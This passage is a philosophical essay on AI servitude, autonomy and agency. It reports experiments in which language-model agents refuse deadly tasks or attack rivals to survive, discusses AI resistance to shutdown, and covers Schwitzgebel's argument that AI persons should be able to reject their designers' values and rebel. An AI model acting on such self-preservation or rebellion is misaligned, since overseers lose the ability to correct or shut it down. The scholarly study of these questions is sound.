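
Petersen also doesn't defend designing people to sacrifice themselves. He thinks it would be wrong to design people who crave tasks that are dangerous for them, and he calls the case of the talking cow that wants to be eaten "probably impermissible". But these limits are hard to reconcile with his argument. If a strong desire to do laundry makes a life of laundry good for the person who wants it, a strong desire to be eaten should make being eaten good for the cow. To deny this, he needs to say that some things are bad for people even if they want them wholeheartedly, and his critics can then say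 the same about a life of service.

### Servility without regret

Bales tests Petersen's view on a favourable case. He imagines AI servants with roughly human intelligence who enjoy their work, never act immorally, could leave whenever they liked, have wanted to serve since they came into existence and want nothing else. He argues that even these servants would have impaired autonomy, because their desires are derivative. A servant wants to vacuum because some human wants a clean room, and someone who always checks what another person wants before wanting anything is hardly governing their own life.

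Bales compares AI servants with a wife the philosopher Thomas Hill described in 1973. She buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants. Most people would say something has gone wrong with her autonomy, even if she is content. Bales attributes this to her lack of self-respect, and notes that an AI servant would be even more servile, since the wife presumably has some desires of her own.

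A defender of servants could accept that the wife lacks self-respect but deny that this affects her autonomy. She may have considered other ways of living and freely chosen a bad one. Bales makes the admittedly controversial assumption that autonomy depends partly on what a person wants and how they relate to others. His argument also applies better to Robo-Jeeves than to Sun Probe, which would still want to study the Sun even if every human lost interest in the Sun. To argue that Sun Probe lacks autonomy, he can still appeal to the makers' reasons for giving it that desire, or to Mele's point about desires that a being can't shed.

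Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, sets developmental history aside and asks what a finished person should be like. His example is Klara, the narrator of a novel by Kazuo Ishiguro, an artificial companion who would gladly give her life to improve her owner's even modestly. He calls an AI "safe" if we can rely on it not to act against human interests and "aligned" if its goals match human goals. A person here is anything with moral standing similar to a human being's. He argues:

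1. Safe and aligned AI systems can't reject their designers' values and rebel against oppression.
2. Any AI system with human-like moral standing should be able to do both.
3. So no AI system with human-like moral standing should be safe and aligned.

Perhaps Klara could rebel but never would. To cover that case, Schwitzgebel offers a second version in which a person should also have some tendency to question their designers' values and resist oppression. One of his reasons is that we ought to recognise everyone's moral worth, and it would be odd to make an exception for ourselves.

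He doesn't object to service or sacrifice as such. He describes Cam, who has cleaned up in a university cafeteria since the 1980s because he enjoys it and it leaves him time to read and ride his motorcycle. Cam would quit if conditions became bad enough. Similarly, a soldier may admirably die to save a child, but dying to save the child's left hand would be a mistake. A perfectly safe and aligned AI would have to sacrifice itself in both cases.

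One reply is that the first premise depends on fairly strong definitions, as Schwitzgebel recognises. An AI that counted its own interests equally with ours would refuse to die to save somebody's hand, but we might still trust it never to attack anyone without serious provocation, and many people would call that safe. Another reply is that a powerful AI ready to rebel could endanger everyone. Schwitzgebel takes this risk seriously and would set his policy aside if creating one safe and aligned superintelligence were the only way to save humanity. Otherwise, he says, people who want safe and aligned AI should build systems that aren't persons.

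Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that every designed willingness to die is objectionable. Sun Probe could value its own life properly, be ready to resist mistreatment and still judge that this mission was worth dying for.

### Wronging someone by creating them

The complaint about makers faces its own difficulty, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. Petersen argues that if you press the button for the laundry-lover, you haven't wronged the laundry-lover, whose only alternative was never to exist. Pressing the button for a sculptor would have created somebody else. Petersen allows that it may still be worse to create the laundry-lover instead of the sculptor, because the world would then contain less well-being. But if you could press both buttons, he sees nothing wrong with adding a second worthwhile life.

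Bales replies that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. If a husband secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier, he may wrong her even if she is no worse off. Bales also cites Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery, which seems wrong even if the child's life is better than no life. Schwitzgebel adds the example of parents who give a child nine happy years and then kill it painlessly so they can spend their money on other things.

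These examples show that giving someone existence doesn't excuse whatever comes with it. But they are imperfect analogies for Sun Probe, because the slave and the nine-year-old suffer a further wrong after they are born, whatever their parents' reasons for having them. Nobody does anything to Sun Probe after its launch that it would object to, so if its makers did anything wrong, it was in how they designed it.

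Two plausible explanations of that wrong do not require first proving that Sun Probe lacks autonomy. The first is that makers would probably owe such beings special duties, similar to those that parents owe their children, as Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. Parents who raised a child to want an early death that benefited them would fail in those duties, however sincerely the child wanted it. The second, an objection that Schwitzgebel mentions from the same debate, is that creating servile beings shows the vice of manipulativeness, a fault in the maker that would remain even if the servant were perfectly autonomous.

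If a state raises orphans to die for it, one of them might read widely, argue with his teachers, consider deserting and finally decide that the country is worth defending. If he then throws himself on a grenade, the sacrifice is his own, but the state still wronged him by raising him for that purpose.

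## What follows for attributing agency to AI systems

The orphan who throws himself on a grenade owns his sacrifice, even though the state raised him to make it. Few people would say the same about any AI system in use today. The usual reason is that its goals come from the people who built it or told it what to do. This is the programming objection:

1. Other people set an AI system's goals.
2. Nothing whose goals others set is a genuine agent.
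3. So no AI system is a genuine agent.

If this is right, a machine that destroyed itself for its makers could never be doing so as an agent, however well it reasoned.

### Three versions of the objection

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, compare machine-learning systems with a bacterium, which they count as a basic agent because it keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive. They think that AI systems only seem to pursue goals, because they work within objectives that people programmed in advance. They also require an agent to change its behaviour through experience, and object that large language models such as ChatGPT don't learn from what happens while people use them.

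Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, sets a higher standard. He holds that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, alternative courses of action, a conscious decision and responsibility. He says that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and behave deterministically, apart from randomness that developers add. If a system doesn't do what its makers want, they modify it, as they would any other tool. Rehak also worries that calling these systems agents distracts attention from the companies and authorities that build, buy and use them.

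A third version comes from Aristotle, who distinguished natural things from artefacts. An oak grows and reproduces because of its own nature. A bed burns because it is wood, but its purpose comes from the people who make it and sleep in it. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, treats advanced AI systems as complex artefacts whose ends come from outside, through design, training and deployment. He accepts that a lot may happen inside such a system, including feedback and even self-modification, but thinks it all happens within ends that people have imposed.

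### Do other people's goals rule out agency?

Evolved animals are not a counterexample to the second premise. No bee chose to care about her nest, but nobody set that goal for her either, because natural selection isn't a person. (The parity argument between people and robots has the same problem.) To test the premise, we need a living thing whose goals a person did set.

Suppose a biologist, for her own reasons, edits a bacterium's genes so that it swims towards a pollutant and feeds on it. The bacterium still steers, corrects its course and starves if it fails. If the original was an agent, the edited one seems to be one too, especially since a chance mutation could have produced the same organism. So the second premise seems false for minimal agency. Formosa and colleagues could reply that the bacterium counts as an agent because it maintains itself, which AI systems don't do. But that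 is a different objection, because it doesn't depend on who set the goal.

People also often take on goals from others. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) gives the example of a driverless car whose passenger chooses the destination. A human taxi driver gets his destination in the same way and is still an agent. Unlike the car, the driver has a further goal of his own, such as earning a living, which gives him a reason to go where the passenger wants. But such a reason can't be necessary for every kind of agency, because a bee has no further reason for defending her nest.

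The premise is more plausible for autonomous agency. Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people who grow up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems can't critically revise. This is a good reason to doubt that such a system owns its values, but oppressed people still act, so it is a poor reason to deny that the system acts at all. For example, a woman raised to put her husband's wishes first still acts intentionally when she makes his dinner.

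### Does training resemble evolution, learning or design?

The first premise makes it sound as if programmers write down what an AI system should want. For a language model, this is misleading. Developers first train the model to predict text. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and the training procedure calculates a penalty:

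$$L = -\ln p$$

The penalty is about 2.3 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.1, and about 0.7 if the probability was 0.5. The procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the penalty, and repeats this a huge number of times. In later stages, developers often use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks.

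Chai and Railton point out that the first stage relies on fairly generic learning algorithms and a lot of data, not on explicit rules. The result has something in common with all three sources of dispositions discussed above.

| Question | Natural selection | An animal's learning | Design | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does somebody choose the target? | No | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
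| Does somebody work out the resulting disposition in detail? | No | No | Usually | No |
| What changes? | A population | One animal | A plan or prototype | One network |
| Do the results of its own behaviour shape it? | Only by affecting who reproduces | Often | No | Not in text prediction, but yes in reinforcement learning |

Training is like evolution in that small changes add up to something nobody planned in detail. But training doesn't need a population in which some members leave more offspring than others, and the developers do have an aim. They resemble a dog breeder, who knows what she wants from a guard dog but can't specify the connections in its brain.

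The comparison with learning matters most for Dretske's theory, which requires a state to gain control of behaviour through the individual's own experience. Text prediction resembles the training of the bee that got a shock after every puff of lemon scent, because the next word is the same whatever the model predicts. Reinforcement learning is closer to the training of the rat that gets food only if it presses the lever. So a model trained by reinforcement learning has a better claim than Sun Probe at launch to act because of what its internal states mean. It also has a better claim to pass Butlin's stricter test, which requires a system to learn from the consequences of its outputs.

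But learning from consequences doesn't make the final goal the system's own. Chai and Railton describe AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. According to its developers, it improved as they took away human input. It found new ways of winning, but people had decided that it should try to win. Chai and Railton say that people still set most of the goals of current AI agents, which have freedom mainly over sub-goals and plans. They add that nothing in the idea of agency requires people to set an agent's goals.

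Some of those sub-goals may be unintended. Fourie uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which says that achieving a certain end requires certain conditions. Self-preservation is one example because, as Sekatskaya pointed out, a system with long-term goals has to keep running. Fourie thinks similar behaviour can also arise when training, users' requests and the surrounding infrastructure interact in ways nobody foresaw. The first premise is therefore roughly true of the final goals of current systems, but not of everything they aim at.

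Formosa and colleagues' complaint that language models stop learning is harder to answer. Developers usually keep a model's parameters fixed while people use it. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, would consider this important. They divide systems into three classes:

- Class I systems react to their input and have no memory, like a simple thermostat.
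- Class II systems may have a memory, but they always transform information by the same rule.
- Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of their own past activity.

They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't enough to make a system an agent. A language model is in Class III during training. In use, its fixed parameters suggest Class II, but earlier text in a conversation affects how much weight it gives to the next sentence, so you could argue that its effective rule keeps changing. The classification depends partly on where you draw the line between a system's rule and its state. If you count everything in a brain as its state and the laws of physics as its rule, even a brain follows a fixed rule.

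### The case for artificial agency

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives a more positive answer. He thinks a system has free will if it meets three conditions: it acts on states such as beliefs and desires, it has alternative possibilities to choose from, and those states control what it does. We should judge whether a system meets them by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to see it that way. He isn't trying to show that any current system has free will.

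This is close to Dennett's view, but List is more of a realist. He treats the success of an explanation as evidence that the system really has the relevant capacities, just as the success of a theory that includes gravity is evidence that gravity exists. He also denies that thermostats and simple chess programs have free will, because we can explain their behavior at least as well without mentioning choices.

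Rehak claims that AI systems have no internal representation of their situation at all. List cites evidence against this from Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models had learned representations of space and time. These representations held up when the wording of the prompt changed, and individual units in the networks reliably encoded spatial or temporal coordinates. This makes a blanket denial of representation hard to defend, but it doesn't establish that the models have desires, because representing the world is different from wanting something.

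List's reply to the point about determinism depends on distinguishing levels of description. Suppose a system is considering whether to send an email. That describes its state in terms of beliefs and goals, but its detailed state could be either A, which always leads to sending the email, or B, which always leads to deleting it. Each detailed state has only one possible outcome, but the higher-level state has two. List thinks the higher level is the one that matters for choice.

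A sceptic will say that the system is in fact in state A, so it could never have deleted the email, and that deletion only seems possible because we don't know the details. This is a serious objection, but it would apply equally to a deterministic human brain. So Rehak can't use determinism against machines alone unless he can show that brains are different. The randomness that developers add also makes little difference, since a twitch isn't an action, whether it's random or predictable.

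Complexity alone is not enough reason to see a system as making choices. List suggests that it is enough if it makes other explanations practically infeasible. But the weather is also too complex for us to work out in full detail, and we don't explain storms by what they want. Complexity only rules out one kind of explanation. We also need evidence that explaining a system by its goals works well, for example by correctly predicting what it will do when its usual method fails.

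Butlin has a more specific argument about reinforcement learning, which Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, reports. In model-based reinforcement learning, a system represents how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, and how valuable each outcome is. It can then calculate the expected value of an action *a*:

$$EV(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,V(s)$$

If a delivery robot has a 0.9 chance of getting a parcel through a tunnel, and delivery is worth 10 and failure is worth nothing, the expected value of using the tunnel is 9. If the customer cancels, delivery is worth 0, so the expected value also falls to 0 and the robot has no reason to set off. A simpler system that had learned only that entering the tunnel is worth 9 would keep entering it until experience lowered that value. Adams and Dickinson tested for the same difference in rats by making them dislike sugar.

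Butlin concludes that model-based systems act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals. Dung thinks that acting for reasons usually takes more than this. Parts of a person's brain may calculate outcomes in ways that the person can't reflect on or consciously experience, and we wouldn't call the results intentional actions. He proposes that a system is an intentional agent if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and revise or endorse them, but he leaves open whether there are other ways to qualify.

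By the definitions used here, the systems Butlin describes come close to intentional agency, because they act on representations of how things are and of which outcomes are better. The reflection Dung describes belongs mostly to autonomous agency. Butlin and Dung may disagree more about what "acting for a reason" should mean than about what these systems can do.

### Dung's five dimensions and a coding agent

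Dung doesn't think a single scale can capture agency. Like Crook, he prefers a profile, but his has five dimensions. A coding agent is a good system to try it on. Such an agent is a language model with tools that let it search files, edit software and run tests. Suppose an engineer asks one to fix a bug and then leaves it to work.

| Dimension | What Dung looks for | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|
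| Goal-directedness | At least, aiming for certain states despite disturbances; at a high level, choosing actions by the value of their outcomes | Meets the minimum, because it tries another fix when a test fails; the higher level is uncertain |
| Autonomy | At least, starting its own activity; at a high level, also relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Low, because it waits for a request, though it then continues unaided and has learned most of what it knows |
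| Efficacy | Affecting the world without somebody else stepping in | Low to moderate, because it changes software directly but people usually supervise it |
| Planning | A learned grasp of what is useful for later goals, and plans over long periods | Moderate, because it can take many steps that depend on one another, but it may keep little from one job to the next |
| Intentionality | Beliefs, and the ability to reflect on reasons and endorse or revise them | Uncertain, because it can write about its reasons, but the text may not describe what actually produced its behaviour |

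Tools greatly affect these scores. Dung says a language model without tools has no efficacy, because it only gives text to a person who decides what to do with it. But his standard for high efficacy requires successful action in the physical world, which seems too strict, since an agent that deletes a hospital's records has affected the world more than a robot that moves a chair.

An experimenter could test the higher level of goal-directedness by devaluing the outcome, as with the rats. They could leave a note among the project's files saying that the company is about to delete the whole program. If the agent reads the note, stops repairing the program and reports back, this suggests that its work depended on the value of the result. Telling the agent to stop wouldn't show much, because it might just be following the instruction. The experimenter would need to repeat the test with differently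 worded notes to make sure that the agent wasn't reacting to a particular phrase.

Comparing the coding agent with a honeybee shows why a profile is useful. The bee starts her own activity and acts directly on the physical world, so she scores higher on autonomy and efficacy. The coding agent probably scores higher on planning. Dung says one system has more agency than another, without qualification, only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By that rule, neither has more agency than the other.

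### Models that have to cross poison

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested something close to self-sacrifice. They put agents running on eight different language models in a simulated 30-by-30 grid. Moving uses energy, certain squares provide it, and an agent that runs out "dies" and disappears. The instructions describe these rules without telling the agent to survive.

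In one experiment, the instructions also told the agent to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. In the dangerous version, they told it that it had to cross a poison area to get there and included the warning "if you step on a poison zone, you will die soon". In the safe version, the agent had a harmless route. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent complied.

| Model | Safe route | Poison |
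|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models put self-preservation before their task. They think the models picked up survival strategies from human writing, which is full of them. The samples seem to have been tiny. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six runs per condition, so 33 percent would mean two runs out of six. For a single model, chance alone would produce a drop from six runs to two about 6 percent of the time. But three models showed the same drop, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

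It is less clear that the reluctant agents were trying to survive. The task was to collect the treasure, and an agent that cared only about the treasure would still have no reason to set off if it expected to die on the way. In the poison condition, even the models that always complied got only about seven squares north on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, presumably because the poison killed them before they arrived. If so, they died without collecting the treasure, and the agents that held back may have understood the task better.

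Imitation is another possible explanation. Stories about people facing deadly poison usually describe them hesitating, and the instructions used the word "die". A stricter experiment would compare several outcomes of stepping on the dangerous squares:

- The agent "dies", as in the original.
- The agent stops running, in neutral language that doesn't mention death.
- The agent "dies", but only after delivering the treasure.
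- The agent survives but can't complete the task.

An agent that imitates stories should respond mainly to the word "die". An agent that cares only about the task should avoid the squares when crossing them would make the task impossible, and cross them when it can deliver the treasure first. An agent that aims to survive should avoid the first three outcomes, whatever the wording.

A second experiment by Masumori and Ikegami shows how much the wording of the instructions can matter. They placed two agents side by side with very little energy and no way to find more. Each could share its energy or kill the other and take what it had. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of runs, but in only 17 percent when the instructions included one more sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game". The same sentence reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's attack rate from 50 percent to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed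 at 50 percent. The Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its energy, although this could shorten its own life.

GPT-4o's aggression mostly disappears when the model treats the situation as a game, which Masumori and Ikegami take as a sign that the aggression reflects a genuine survival instinct. But you would expect people to fight *more* readily in a game, where nobody really dies. It is at least as likely that the extra sentence made the model play a different character. Masumori and Ikegami leave open whether they found genuine goals or sophisticated pattern matching.

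But sensitivity to wording doesn't prove that a model is only imitating. A soldier also behaves differently when he learns that an attack is just an exercise, because his beliefs have changed. The test is whether the behaviour changes when the facts change and stays the same when only the phrasing does. One result from preliminary trials supports the experimenters here, since replacing "attack and kill" with "attack" or "attack and eliminate" made little difference.

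### How hard language models try

The poison experiment asked what happens when a task conflicts with survival. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully models use their abilities to pursue a goal that somebody gives them. They define goal-directedness as

$$GD = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

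where *R* is average performance: what the model actually achieves, what random choices would achieve, and what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose the goal is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choices give an average of 15 centimetres, full use of the model's abilities would give 17, and it actually gets 16, then its score is 0.5. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it does the best it can.

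To estimate a model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested it on parts of the task separately. For example, they asked it to work out the height of a single block from unreliable measurements, with no limit on the number of measurements. They tested eight models from early 2025 or earlier, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when finding a block's height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most of them then built worse towers than they could have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

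The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, it was also similar in a test of how readily they rebuilt a fallen tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it worse, but encouragement fell far short of closing the gap. This suggests that persistence is a fairly stable feature of a model and not just an effect of the prompt.

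Everitt and colleagues' results don't show that the models have goals of their own, because the experimenters supplied every goal they measured. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with careful measurement. They compare this to animals, which always have to balance a task against saving energy. A low score could therefore mean that a model pursues goals weakly, or that it pursues a different goal well.

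A high score doesn't prove agency. A torpedo that steers as well as its mechanism allows would score 1, while a lazy person who could do much better would score less.

### Accepting or resisting shutdown

We cannot safely infer that an AI system lacks goals of its own because it lets people turn it off without protest, or that it has such goals because it resists.

Accepting shutdown doesn't show that a system lacks agency. A soldier can accept death, and an octopus mother stops eating while she looks after her eggs. A system might accept shutdown because it represents its task as complete, or because it gives more weight to its operators' wishes than to continuing. The same behaviour could also come from a system that has no representation of shutdown, or one that is repeating a response that training rewarded.

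Some developers write down the dispositions they want. Fourie describes constitutional AI, in which a short list of principles guides training, and Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models. Such a document is good evidence of what a developer intends. If the developer uses it to ask a model not to resist shutdown, and the model doesn't resist, the simplest explanation is that the training worked. But parents also write down rules for their children, and a child may keep them from habit, from fear or because she agrees with them. The document shows where the disposition probably came from, but not how it works.

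Resisting shutdown doesn't show that agency is present, either. Science fiction contains many computers that refuse to be switched off, so a model that has learned to continue stories may produce the same lines when prompted with a similar scene. Training can also reinforce resistance by accident if a system is rewarded for finishing tasks and can't finish them once it is off. Such a system might have learned a fixed response, or it might be working out that it needs to keep running. Only the second would be evidence of intentional agency. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases of AI agents acting outside their assigned scope, and such disobedience needs the same careful interpretation.

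Kagan and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't establish agency, since very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They suggest looking at how a system processes information. List's condition of causal control offers one way to do this. A goal controls an action only if the system wouldn't have acted that way without the goal, and would have acted that way in similar circumstances with it.

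Suppose researchers find an internal state in an AI system that seems to represent the goal of finishing a task, and can strengthen or weaken that state. They could give the system some tasks that require it to keep running and others that it can complete only by shutting itself down. If strengthening the state makes the system resist shutdown in the first kind of task and shut itself down in the second, the goal is probably guiding its behaviour. If the system resists shutdown in both, it may have a separate goal of survival, or just a habit of resisting.

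This would be good evidence that a machine shut itself down for the sake of its task. The shutdown might still not be self-sacrifice. Like a Sun Probe that has sent a copy of its mind home, a language model loses little when one run ends, because its parameters usually remain intact and thousands of other copies may be running. Permanently deleting every copy would be closer to death, if anything that happens to a language model can be compared to death.

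### Moral status and responsibility

Dung notes that, on the dominant view, moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. None of his five dimensions requires consciousness, so on that view a system could score highly on all of them and still have no moral status.

Some philosophers think a certain kind of agency is enough for moral status, even without sentience. Dung doesn't take a position, but he explains which dimensions of agency would matter. A system that doesn't prefer anything can't have interests based on agency, so minimal goal-directedness is necessary. It isn't sufficient, because the system's interests may not matter to it in any morally relevant way. Long-term planning could give a system an interest in not dying, since death would frustrate its plans. And if a system can reflect on its interests and endorse them, it might come to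 care about them in a way that others should respect. This last idea favours Sun Probe over the honeybee. That seems wrong if the bee can suffer and the probe can't, though the probe that Schwitzgebel and Garza describe can.

Responsibility also requires more than agency. A bear that steals food from campers is acting, but Formosa and colleagues point out that nobody should blame it, because we don't normally think moral requirements apply to bears. List similarly holds that responsibility requires both free will and the capacity for moral thought. Formosa and colleagues think, however, that an AI system without consciousness might one day be a limited kind of moral agent, even though nobody could wrong it.

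Rehak's concern that talk of AI agency lets companies escape blame is reasonable, but we can hold companies responsible without denying that AI systems are agents. A dog is an agent, and its owner may still be answerable if it bites someone. An officer who sends a soldier on a pointless suicide mission is to blame for the soldier's death, even though the soldier chose to obey. If a delivery robot with faulty brakes drives into a river to avoid hitting a child, it may have guided itself there for the child's sake, but the company that sent it out would still be answerable for the brakes.
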